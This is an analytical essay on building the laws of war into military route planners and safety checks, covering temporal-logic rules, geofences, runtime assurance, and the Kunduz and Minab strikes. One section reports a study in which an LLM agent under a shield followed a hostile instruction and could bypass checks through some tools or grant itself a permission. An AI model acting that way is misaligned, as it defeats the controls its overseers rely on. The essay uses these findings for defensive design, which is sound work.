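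The ban depends on what a vehicle carries, so it covers a hired civilian lorry full of shells. It probably also covers an empty supply robot on its way back, because the robot is itself military material. But wounded soldiers are also military personnel, so a literal rule would keep ambulances out of a zone that exists to shelter the wounded. The staff must therefore exempt medical transport. A robot that takes ammunition forward and brings casualties back changes category halfway, so the planner needs the load for each leg of the trip rather than one label per vehicle.

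The period of validity begins and ends with events, not on fixed dates. Under Article 7 of the draft, a zone is validly established once the other side has received notice of it, though that side can refuse to recognise a zone that does not meet the conditions. Under Article 9, the other side can declare itself no longer bound if a supervisory commission reports a breach that goes uncorrected for five days. Somebody has to enter each of these events in the planner's database. If the notice reaches a ministry at 09:00 and the database at 14:00, the software may send convoys through the zone for five hours after the ban began.

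With these decisions made, the staff can write the rule in temporal logic. Let L mean that the vehicle carries a military load, V that the zone is in force, and Z that the vehicle is inside the polygon. The ban is then

□((L ∧ V) → ¬Z).

The box means "at every moment of the mission", so the formula means that whenever the vehicle carries a military load and the zone is in force, the vehicle is outside the polygon.

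If the parties create a zone around a robot that is already on the road, the robot breaks the formula at once, whatever it does next. Engineers could instead forbid only entry, and add a duty to leave:

□((L ∧ N ∧ Z) → ◇[0,15] ¬Z).

Here N marks the moment when the zone takes effect, and the diamond means "at some moment within the next 15 minutes". The draft agreement contains no such time limit, so a lawyer should approve the number. The change also lets a robot enter as a medical transport and pick up ammunition inside the zone. The treaty forbids this, but the robot satisfies both rules because it never enters with a military load.

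### What has worked for traffic law

Researchers on self-driving cars have more experience translating law into rules a planner can use. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys their work. Research groups have written German motorway rules, such as keeping a safe distance and overtaking only on the left, in temporal logic. One group later added right of way and traffic lights at city junctions. Another proved properties of a safe-distance rule with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. One planner looks up the rules for the current road in a database and disables any manoeuvre that would break them, so the car cannot overtake in a no-passing zone. Deleting the links in a hospital zone from the map similarly prevents a planner from choosing a route through it.

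Some traffic rules are vague, such as a duty to keep a "sufficient" distance. Signal temporal logic helps by calculating how far a vehicle is from breaking a rule. If a convoy must stay 60 metres from a zone's boundary and passes it at 340 metres, the margin is 280 metres. But a lawyer still has to justify the choice of 60 metres. Manas and colleagues describe a pipeline that turns legal text into structured English and then into Boolean logic, with legal experts checking the result.

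Encoding an entire traffic code is still laborious, according to the survey, and researchers often start with a subset such as motorway driving. Armed forces would have some disadvantages that car makers do not. Traffic law is public and changes slowly, and much of it is posted on roadside signs, whereas an agreement on a hospital zone may be a day old and known to only a few officers. But the strict bans on military movement are fewer and simpler than the rules for a busy junction.

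### Why constant care has no formula

The duty to take constant care to spare civilians cannot be written as a formula like the one for the hospital zone. That formula tests one route at a time, and anyone with the position data can compute the answer. Whether a convoy took constant care depends on the other routes it could have used, what the staff knew about them, and how much delay or danger to soldiers was reasonable.

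Engineers can write rules that stand in for a legal duty, such as "stay 100 metres from schools between 07:30 and 15:00". Such a rule is useful, but a convoy could obey it and still breach the duty by driving too fast through a market. A convoy could also break the rule without breaching the duty if the enemy had mined the other road and the school it passed was closed for the holidays.

### Probabilistic mission design

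Map data are never exact, so it may be uncertain whether a rule applies near a boundary. *Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design* (Kohaut, Hohmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for civilian drones that accounts for this uncertainty along with the usual objectives of flight planning.

The method begins with OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. The researchers assumed that the position of each feature had an error with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and generated 50 shifted copies of the map. If a point lies over a park in 40 of the 50 copies, the program estimates a probability of 0.8 that a drone there is over the park. It uses the copies in a similar way for distances to roads and buildings.

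An engineer then writes the legal rules as logical statements about these relations. In the test, a drone below 100 metres with a standard licence could fly over parks or close to main roads, and every drone had to stay more than 200 metres from government offices and embassies. The program combines the rules with the uncertain map and computes, for each point in the air, the probability that a drone there would comply with all of them.

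The route search treats this probability as one of five objectives, alongside noise, radio reception, energy and the risk of injuring people below. It runs Dijkstra's algorithm with several sets of weights, smooths the resulting paths, and improves them with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines them. The output is a Pareto set, a group of routes where none can improve on one objective without doing worse on another. A separate clearance step averages the probability of compliance over a route's waypoints and rejects the route if the average is below a threshold. The program can then look for mission settings, such as a different licence, that would let the route pass.

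Kohaut and colleagues tested the planner on 13 by 13 kilometres of Paris, with two routes in each square kilometre. They measured the share of routes that clearance rejected, averaged over all possible thresholds:

| Routes chosen for | Standard licence | Expanded licence |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of injury | 0.799 | 0.108 |
| Low noise | 0.188 | 0.056 |
| Good radio reception | 0.784 | 0.112 |
| Low energy use | 0.791 | 0.112 |
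| Compliance | 0.213 | 0.037 |
| Balance of all five | 0.384 | 0.075 |

If the thresholds run from 0 to 1, each figure equals one minus the average clearance score. The low-energy routes under a standard licence therefore averaged only a 21 per cent probability of compliance at each waypoint. This is measured evidence from civil routing that routes planned without regard to a rule will often break it. The low-noise routes were an exception, but they complied only as a by-product of minimising noise, probably because drone noise matters less above busy roads and the rules allowed low flight there.

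The paper's best-known result is a cut of about 80 per cent in rejections of balanced routes, from 0.384 to 0.075. It came from switching to the expanded licence, which lifted every restriction except the distance from government buildings and embassies, so the routes themselves did not have to improve. A military version of this feature would need limits, because a program that is free to search over legal status might propose labelling a supply flight as medical to gain protections that medical aircraft have and supply drones lack.

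The clearance test is also unsuitable for an absolute ban, because it averages the probability of compliance over all waypoints. A 10-kilometre route with waypoints every 5 metres has about 2,000 of them. A drone that crosses 100 metres of a hospital zone breaches the ban at about 20 of those waypoints, so its average would still be 0.99 if it were certain to comply at the rest. Testing the worst waypoint would catch the crossing, as would capping the probability of entry anywhere along the route.

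Two further limits matter for military use. The evolutionary search is too slow for planning in flight, so Kohaut and colleagues intend it for preparing a network of routes in advance. The rule language also lacks temporal operators, so an engineer can set a whole mission to day or night but cannot state that a relief corridor is closed to supply drones from 08:00 to 14:00.

Writing rules as code brings its own errors. The Paris rules, as printed, define the condition for middle altitudes under one name and use it under another. The mistake may exist only in the paper, but a lawyer reviewing an English summary of the rules could not notice it.

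### Mission plans as legal clauses

A formula in a planner's configuration file can stop matching the order it is supposed to implement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) to keep the two consistent. An officer drafts a mission plan in the usual format for military orders and attaches programmable clauses. Each clause pairs a paragraph of the order with a fixed rule that states a condition, the act permitted or forbidden under it, and any notice required. When a commander approves the plan, this also brings the clauses into force and creates a record of who approved them.

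The example is a search-and-rescue drone in a fictional mountain exercise. Four clauses run on the drone's dedicated chip, which tests each manoeuvre and blocks any that violates them, even without a radio link. Two more run on a central system and check the drone's records once it reconnects. For a supply drone, one of the clauses on the chip could contain the ban on entering a hospital zone, along with the paragraph of the order that imposes it.

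This would make it easier for a legal adviser to compare the wording with the code, and for an investigator to find out who approved both. Someone would still have to make the decisions about ring roads and ambulances. Another problem is that a drone out of contact cannot receive a clause about a zone the parties have just created. Under AULA, the drone's authority to continue lapses when it reaches limits set in the plan. If the limit is 40 minutes without contact, its rules can be at most about 40 minutes out of date.

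AULA is a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among the open questions. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

### Can software make the legal judgement?

Some researchers would go further and have software carry out the legal tests themselves. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, sketch a targeting system that does so. They write IH for the expected incidental harm to civilians and MA for the military advantage of an attack. The attack is proportionate if

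IH / MA ≤ p,

where p is the point at which harm becomes excessive. Another formula minimises harm by choosing the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. A third covers targets of similar value and selects the one whose attack endangers civilians least.

Kwik and colleagues present this as an exploration. They argue that the tests have a structure a program can follow, but do not claim that anyone could build the parts. The formulas also contain legal choices. Suppose one option has a harm of 1 and an advantage of 10, and another has a harm of 4 and an advantage of 50. The ratios of harm to advantage are 0.10 and 0.08, so the formula selects the second option, which has four times the harm. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take feasible precautions to minimise incidental harm, but it contains no such ratio, and no treaty gives a value for p.

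The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* argues that IHL requires people to make legal determinations, and that the people using a system, not the system, must comply with the law. Machines may carry out technical tasks and inform decisions. The submission mentions software that estimates civilian casualties, and suggests tools that warn troops of civilians nearby. But it also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output even when other information contradicts it, which can lead an officer to approve whatever the software recommends.

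The two positions differ less on routes than on attacks. The tests that Kwik and colleagues formalise all concern targeting, so they would apply to a loitering munition but not to an unarmed supply robot. For an agreed hospital zone, people make the legal determination beforehand by deciding that the zone is in force, where its boundary runs and which traffic it excludes. The planner only has to check whether a route crosses the zone, which fits the ICRC's idea of a technical task.

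The dispute applies to routes because of the duty of constant care. By analogy with the rule on similar targets, an engineer could have the planner choose the road that endangers civilians least whenever two roads serve the mission about equally well. The result would depend on what "about equally" means. The column can drive through a crowded market in 22 minutes or around the town in 25. If "about equally" means within 5 minutes, the column must go around the town. If it means within 2 minutes, the rule does not apply and the column may take the market road. In the ICRC's view, software can compute both times and estimate the danger, but an officer has to judge whether the route is acceptable. AULA is compatible with much of this view, since a commander approves its clauses beforehand and the system can refer unresolved cases to a named officer. The harder case is a clause that was sensible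 when approved but no longer fits the situation when the chip applies it.

### No-strike lists and relief notifications

All these methods depend on a map that marks protected places correctly. Armed forces already keep some of this information. US doctrine provides for no-strike lists and restricted target lists, which staff use to decide which potential targets are legitimate (Trusilo and Danks, 2023).

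Military vehicles may lawfully pass most places on a no-strike list, so a route planner cannot treat every entry as closed. Also, an entry that records a hospital as a single point does not show the boundary of any agreed zone around it. Staff would have to separate the places vehicles may pass with care from the areas they may not enter, then add boundaries and times.

Some of the entries come from relief organisations. In Syria, these organisations notified the warring parties of a clinic or convoy by emailing a form to OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid. OCHA passed on the information unchanged and unchecked. The forms could contain errors and inconsistencies, and Trusilo and Danks describe notification systems in general as notoriously unreliable. The systems also vary between wars. The one in Lebanon in 2006 dealt specifically with World Food Programme convoys.

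Trusilo and Danks propose a direct link between relief organisations and the AI systems that armies use to analyse intelligence. The software would verify the sender, compare the reported location with satellite images and other data, and confirm that it had recorded the entry. This would improve on email because an organisation could find out that its clinic was missing from the system before a convoy or an aircraft reached it. But relief organisations have reason to worry about giving precise locations to a party to the war, since some armed groups deliberately attack aid workers. Armies may also fear that an enemy will submit false locations, since a false clinic on a planner's map could close the only good supply road.

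### Kunduz: the aircraft left without the list

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people by MSF's count. The aircraft's human crew chose the building. MSF had given the US military the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on a no-strike list.

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, presented the military's findings the following month, and US Central Command published a redacted investigation report in April 2016. The crew had taken off early after a report that ground troops were in contact with the enemy. They had not received a normal briefing or the no-strike data that would have identified the hospital. The aircraft's email, electronic messaging and video systems failed during the flight.

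The intended target was a building about 400 metres away. When the crew entered its coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed to an open field, so the crew looked for a nearby building that matched the verbal description and settled on the hospital. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the no-strike list, but nobody there realised that the coordinates matched an entry on it.

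The investigators blamed human error, compounded by process and equipment failures. A route planner could fail in the same way if its closed areas arrive in a separate file and a vehicle leaves in a hurry. Engineers can guard against this by programming the planner not to produce a route when that file is missing or out of date.

### Minab: the database was wrong

On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The United States denies this, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, and had not publicly accepted responsibility as of September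 2026.

The Pentagon had not released its investigation by then either. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* had relayed a CNN report of delays in a related intelligence review. Most public information about the causes comes from unnamed officials. Several news outlets repeat the same Bloomberg reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

According to these officials, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by about 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings a year later. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards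 facility, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which also cites an earlier report that targeting staff had used images about seven years old.

The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time for checks. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no one from those teams reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

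AI's role is less clear. Staff used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources, to prepare targets much faster than before. Officials said that some staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data. On the present evidence, the main failure was in the data, which some staff wrongly assumed the software was checking.

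A route planner using the same database would have had no school to avoid, even with a perfectly written rule about schools. Better protection against tampering would not have helped either. AULA would refuse intelligence data if a digital fingerprint showed that someone had altered them, but it would accept an outdated entry that nobody had changed. A more useful safeguard is to store the date when somebody last confirmed each entry and have the planner flag old entries near a proposed route. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some.

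### Places that move and emblems on the ground

Some protected places change faster than a database can be updated. A mobile clinic may work at a crossroads from 09:00 to 12:00 and then leave, or stay late because patients are still waiting. If the planner deletes the entry at noon, it may send a convoy through the waiting patients. If entries never expire, they accumulate and gradually close the road network. One compromise is to keep the crossroads closed after noon and ask someone to confirm whether the clinic has left.

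A change of legal status also needs a person's decision. A hospital can lose its protection from attack if a party uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, but the ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* explains that a warning must come first and that limits on attack remain afterwards. A yes-or-no "protected" field cannot represent these stages. Loss of protection from attack would not by itself open an agreed hospital zone to supply traffic, so the planner should store protection from attack and traffic restrictions separately.

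Cameras could sometimes supply what the map lacks, because hospitals, ambulances and hospital zones may display a red cross or red crescent. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), which analysed several thousand incidents of civilian harm, recommends software that recognises these emblems and alerts the operator. Lewis and Ilachinski note that Australia's armed forces had already shown in field experiments that this was useful. They describe the software as a backup for when people miss an emblem, and warn that an emblem does not prove a site is protected, since the enemy may be misusing it.

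US targeting software may not have this safeguard. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers, and that emblems "appear to be absent" from the training data. It calls for tests that a system fails if it recommends a strike when an emblem is present. The article is a commentary without test results, and much of the relevant information is secret, so it is better evidence of a missing public requirement than of what the models can recognise.

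Emblem recognition would help a supply robot most at the edge of a zone that is missing from its map. The draft agreement requires signs on the zone's outer precincts, so a camera might detect one before the robot drives in. The robot should not treat a road as closed because it sees the same emblem on a passing ambulance. Even a fixed sign does not show where the zone ends or whether the ban on transit is in force. If the robot detects an unexpected emblem on a fixed sign, it should stop outside the zone, if it can do so safely, and ask its operator to check.

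## Can a separate check stop an unlawful route that the planner proposes?

A planner with no data on a hospital zone can still be part of a lawful mission if another component contains the rule protecting the zone and rejects routes that break it. That component can check the finished plan before departure, or each movement during the mission. The planner still minimises time and risk.

A separate check suits armed forces that buy their planners from contractors, because it needs only the planner's output and the vehicle's position. The contractor may keep the planner's code secret and send a new version every few months. If the planner is a learned policy, it also has no graph from which engineers could delete the links through a protected zone.

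### Checking the finished plan

The simplest check runs once, between planning and release. It takes in the waypoints and their arrival times, the load on each leg, and a map of closed areas that shows when each closure applies. It tests every segment of the route against every area closed at the time of travel, and either releases the plan or returns it with a reason.

Testing a route is much easier than finding one. Checking a route of 200 segments against a map with 50 closed areas takes 10,000 comparisons, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The checking program can also be short enough for a second team to read line by line.

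In the convoy example, the planner proposes route A, which runs through the hospital zone and has a cost of 50, and the check rejects it. If the planner can return only its best route, it will propose A again. If it can list routes in order of cost, the next one will probably be a variant of A that uses a different street inside the zone. Suppose the road through the zone has six stretches, each with a choice of two parallel streets, which gives 64 variants. If all of them cost less than route B, which has a cost of 75, the planner will submit every one before B. At 20 seconds per plan, this takes about 21 minutes.

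The delay disappears if the refusal includes the zone's boundary and the planner can delete the links inside it. The next search then returns B. Optimisation software uses the same method, called "lazy constraints", which adds a constraint only when a candidate solution breaks it. After the first refusal, the planner contains the rule, at least for that mission.

The route and the closed areas can both change after departure, so the force should repeat the check on every repaired route and whenever the map changes, for as long as it can contact the vehicle.

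### Geofences that block and geofences that warn

A geofence runs the test on board the vehicle and repeats it throughout the trip. Fortune (2015) described the geofence that DJI, a Chinese maker of consumer drones, then used. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user near a restricted area and would not enter it. Users with verified accounts could unlock some of the zones themselves.

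On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI, 2025). The app still displays a warning but no longer stops users from flying inside the zones, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries in 2024, and it extended the change to all its remaining markets in November 2025 (DJI, 2025).

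DJI reasoned that operators bear final responsibility for a flight, and that aviation authorities now publish their own maps and can identify drones by radio. It also argued that the system had always been a tool for education and never for enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it stopped drones from crossing boundaries.

The company replaced its own zone data with the US aviation authority's at the same time, so some boundaries probably moved. But even with an identical map, the update would have changed what the drone does at a boundary. An officer who sees a hospital zone on a military planner's screen can't tell from the map alone whether the vehicle will stop there. Each closed area needs a setting for whether it blocks the vehicle or only triggers a warning, and for who may unlock it. An agreed hospital zone should block the vehicle, and the operator should not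 be able to unlock it. A warning may be enough for a street near a school if somebody is watching the screen, but it has no effect on a robot that has lost its radio link.

### When the estimated position is wrong

A geofence checks the vehicle's estimated position, which may be wrong. Jamming drowns out satellite signals so the receiver cannot fix its position, while spoofing imitates them and produces a false position, according to KURV's *Europe Faces Stray Ukrainian Drones As Kyiv Targets Russian Oil Exports*. When a drone is jammed, its software can detect that it has lost its position and respond, for example by turning back. But a spoofed drone 2 kilometres inside a closed zone may calculate that it is 3 kilometres outside and pass the check.

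Military drones have repeatedly strayed into countries that are not parties to the war in Ukraine. In August 2025 a drone crashed in southern Estonia, and officials there thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone diverted by Russian jamming. The number of cases rose in 2026. On 25 March a drone hit the chimney of an Estonian power station and another exploded in south-eastern Latvia; two nights earlier, one had come down in Lithuania, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Ukraine was attacking Russian ports on the Baltic that week, and Estonia's security service confirmed that the drone at the power station was Ukrainian.

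Drones also crashed in Finland in March and near a Latvian oil storage facility in May, and a NATO fighter shot one down over Estonia on 19 May, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*. The Latvian crash set off a political crisis that brought down the government. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reported at least four drones in Baltic airspace in the night before 11 November. On 27 November, another briefly crossed into Latvia, whose military did not identify its origin, according to *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026).

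Jamming and spoofing are the likely causes, but nobody has proved this for each drone. Ukraine accuses Russia of redirecting the drones on purpose, and Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat* reports that Russia accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover. Military Times reports that some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, a distance over which small navigation errors grow. It is unclear whether the drones carried geofences. The cases are good evidence that a drone can end up over the wrong country despite its planned route, and they are a reason to doubt any check that relies on satellite navigation alone.

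The check can allow for uncertainty about the drone's position. Suppose a drone loses its satellite signal and navigates by motion sensors, with a position error that grows by 1 per cent of the distance flown. After 300 kilometres the error may be 3 kilometres, so the check should treat every boundary as 3 kilometres closer. To guard against spoofing, the software can compare the satellite position with one from motion sensors or a camera, and reject the satellite position if the two diverge.

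A check that relies on a false position can even cause a violation. Suppose a drone is flying between two closed zones 6 kilometres apart and is 1 kilometre from the western one. A spoofed signal makes it appear to be at the edge of the eastern zone, so the geofence turns it west, into the zone it would otherwise have missed.

### Runtime assurance

A geofence that blocks a route must also give the vehicle an alternative action. A ground robot can usually stop, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying. Runtime assurance is the general method for this. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as separating the enforcement of safety limits from every other objective. A primary controller, which may be a person, an optimiser or a neural network, proposes each action. A monitor checks the action and the vehicle's state against the limits,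 and a backup controller takes over or modifies the action when necessary.

The US Air Force already uses such a system to keep F-16s from hitting the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

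The monitor must act before the vehicle reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no rule at the moment from states in which the vehicle can still avoid breaking one. A robot that drives at speed v and can brake at rate a needs a distance of

v² / 2a

to stop. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. A robot heading for a hospital zone at that speed, 20 metres from the boundary, has broken no rule yet but can no longer stop in time. A drone at 40 metres per second that banks at 30 degrees has a turning radius of about 280 metres. If it flies straight at the boundary, its monitor has to start the turn at least that far out, plus a margin for wind and position error.

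ASTM International, a standards body, has turned this design into a standard for aircraft, F3269. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped draft the standard's second edition, explain its parts in *ASTM F3269*. The "complex function" is software, such as a learned autopilot, that nobody can certify by ordinary means. A safety monitor checks this function, or the aircraft as a whole, and can trigger a switch that hands control to a simpler recovery function. An input manager checks data from untrusted sources before the monitor uses them. The monitor, switch, recovery function and input manager must all meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. According to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), developers can then upgrade the complex function later with few changes to its approval.

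For route planning, the most useful idea in the standard is "coverage", which requires designers to show that, in each condition where the complex function will operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must add it or forbid operation in that condition. Suppose the drone described above may have to fly between two hospital zones that lie 400 metres apart. It needs about 560 metres to turn around, so it cannot recover by turning back inside the gap. The designers would have to provide another recovery, such as holding a fixed heading until the drone is through, or forbid the drone to enter the gap.

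F3269 supplies no legal rules. Nagarajan and colleagues list the area of operation among the limits a monitor can enforce, but the user has to define that area. ASTM cautions that the architecture will not fit every use.

### Shields and control barrier functions

When a learned policy chooses the next road at each junction, a shield can remove the forbidden roads from its options and let it choose among the rest. The shield must also remove any road that leads only into the forbidden zone, because a robot that enters a one-way street of this kind will have no lawful move at the end.

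Steering is continuous, so a shield for it needs a rule about how fast the vehicle may approach a limit. A control barrier function supplies one. Let h be the distance from the vehicle to the zone's boundary, positive outside the zone. The shield accepts any command that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the distance changes and α is a constant that the engineer chooses. With α at 0.1 per second, a drone 500 metres away may approach at up to 50 metres per second. At 100 metres the limit is 10, and at the boundary it is zero. The drone can still fly along the boundary at full speed, because the limit applies only to movement towards it. If a command breaks the condition, the shield substitutes the nearest command that does not.

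An aircraft may be unable to turn hard enough to meet the condition. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solves this by repeatedly simulating a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state to find how close it would come to a limit. While the margin is large, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the system mixes in more of the backup manoeuvre, until the backup has full control.

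Researchers tested a shield that uses a control barrier function on a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base, in 14 scenarios over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its acceleration, altitude and geofence limits in every test, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A shield can therefore keep an aircraft inside a mapped boundary at fighter-jet speed, as long as the boundary and the aircraft's position are correct.

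### Arkin's "ethical governor"

In 2009, before these flights, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a shield for the laws of war in research for the US Army. He called it an "ethical governor" for armed robots, after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. The governor sits between the robot's decision software and its weapons. It allows the robot to fire only if the mission's orders call for it and no encoded prohibition applies, and then looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to civilians. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld permission to fire because its rules barred attacks there.

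Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and prominent critic of autonomous weapons, argued that no available sensors could reliably tell civilians from combatants, so a governor would apply its rules to the wrong facts. A second objection is the ICRC's view that people must make the legal judgements. Neil Davison of the ICRC adds, in a collection published by UNODA (2017), that nobody can transfer accountability for those judgements to a machine or a program. He writes about autonomous weapons in general and does not discuss Arkin's design.

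Both objections are strongest where the governor has to identify people or weigh harm against military advantage. The cemetery rule is easier to defend because it needs only a boundary and a position. A ban on entering an agreed hospital zone is similar, once people have decided that the zone is in force. But the governor controls firing, not movement, so a supply robot that drives through a hospital zone without shooting would never trigger it.

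### A test on simulated evacuation and supply missions

A check on one action at a time can miss a violation that builds up over several. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield built for this problem. The shield supervises a language-model agent that helps medical staff arrange casualty evacuations. The agent picks landing zones, requests clearances and shares casualty records by calling other software.

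The agent works under three main obligations:

- Aircraft under the protective medical marking may carry nothing outside their medical function.
- Casualty records may go only to facilities with a medical-sharing arrangement, and only with authority for that casualty.
- Urgent casualties must be on their way within an hour.

A helicopter may lawfully display the protective emblem at one time and carry ammunition at another, but it misuses the emblem if it crosses the front line with both. To catch this, the shield must check when the helicopter received the emblem, what is on its load list and where it is going.

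Three checks examine every proposed action. The spatial check tests whether a permitted path leads to something forbidden. It uses a graph that covers both terrain and computer networks, so the same method can test where an aircraft lands and where a record travels. For example, with a required distance of 4 kilometres from any threat, a landing zone 3 kilometres away over open ground fails, while one 2.5 kilometres away passes because high ground masks it. The temporal check tests whether the required events, such as a clearance before a launch, came first and recently enough. In this version, the text check searches classification markings and free-text notes for keywords from a fixed list.

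Each check returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The worst of these becomes the overall verdict. The shield applies the action to a copy of the simulated world, runs the checks there, and carries the action out only if the overall verdict allows it. By default, it refuses definite violations and refers presumed ones to an operator, but it also has a precautionary setting that refuses both.

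The researchers first ran fixed sequences of actions through the shield. For each of two military settings, casualty evacuation and contested supply, they wrote nine sequences that broke a rule and nine lawful ones. In the supply setting, the agent routes convoys, books border crossings and keeps load lists. Each check alone let 78 per cent of the violations through, and the best pair let a third through. With all three checks and the precautionary setting, the shield blocked every violation and no lawful sequence. It did equally well on 400 random variations in each setting. Kekatos and colleagues do not count the supply sequences as independent confirmation because they copy the structure of the evacuation ones.

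The main experiment covered 400 simulated evacuation missions. A simple planning program minimised evacuation time and had no access to the rules on releasing records. Its results with and without the shield were:

| Measure | No shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with a violation | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Missions that delivered the record | 100% | 85.0% |

The shield blocked at least one action in 308 missions. Of these, 248 (80.5 per cent) still ended in a compliant delivery. The planner abandoned the other 60 because no compliant facility was within reach. The median overhead was two extra calls to other software and one extra round of planning.

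These figures depend heavily on the scenarios, which the researchers wrote themselves. The 308 missions with a refusal are exactly 77 per cent of the 400, so the unshielded violation rate probably reflects how often the researchers set up a situation in which the fastest plan broke a rule. They acknowledge that tests designed against one's own specification make it look better. The design also made recovery easy, because each refusal identified the check that had failed. The planner had instructions to try the next facility after a spatial refusal and to seek the missing authority after a temporal one. If it had been told only that its plan was refused, it could not have known which instruction to follow.

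The experiment also tested a different kind of rule from a transit ban. The planner had to choose a facility that could lawfully receive a record, whereas a convoy has to find a lawful path to a fixed destination. The closest match to a transit ban is a group of supply sequences in which a convoy leaves a permitted corridor. The spatial check caught these, but the sequences were fixed, so no planner had to find another road afterwards.

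A smaller trial used a real language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, for 12 runs in each condition. When the researchers inserted a hostile instruction, the model reached the forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the shield and in none with it. Without the hostile instruction, it reached that state in 1 of 12 runs without the shield and in none with it. The shield still refused an average of 4.6 actions per run when there was no hostile instruction, so even an agent that is not under attack can lose time to refusals. The model is very small by 2026 standards, and 12 runs are too few for a reliable rate.

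### Missing rules and ways around the check

A separate check can omit a constraint just as the planner can. If nobody enters the hospital zone into the check, it passes route A. It also passes a route through a zone if a faulty map misplaces it. Coverage in the sense of F3269 helps if staff apply it to rules as well as to flight conditions. They can list every limit in force in the area, note which component enforces each one, and hold back missions where any limit is unenforced. But the list will omit any zone that the staff don't know about.

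The check must also cover every way the vehicle can receive a route. When Kekatos and colleagues tested their own enforcement, they found that several of the agent's tools could bypass the spatial check and produce a forbidden result. The agent could also issue itself a permission that was supposed to come from someone else. They fixed both faults and added a test that tries every tool able to place a record somewhere forbidden and checks that each attempt is refused.

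A force could run the same kind of test on its vehicles. A supply robot may get its route from the planner, the repair routine, a file an operator loads by hand or an operator's joystick. Engineers can use each of these to direct the robot into a dummy closed zone on a training ground and see whether it stops. They also need to make sure the planning software cannot mark a zone as expired or relabel a supply run as medical transport, since either change would lift the restriction.

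### Constraint, check or both?

In the convoy example, the two designs give different results even when both use the correct rule. With the constraint in the planner, the convoy takes route B and arrives after 55 minutes. If the rule is instead only in the vehicles' geofence, and the zone begins 25 minutes along route A, the convoy drives to the boundary, stops, returns to the depot and then takes route B. It arrives after 105 minutes, including 50 minutes of needless exposure to the enemy. Checking the route before release avoids the wasted trip but requires another round of planning.

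| | Constraint in the planner | Separate check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First route proposed | Best lawful route | Possibly an unlawful one | Best lawful route |
| Planner with secret code or a learned policy | Hard to add | Works | Check works alone if necessary |
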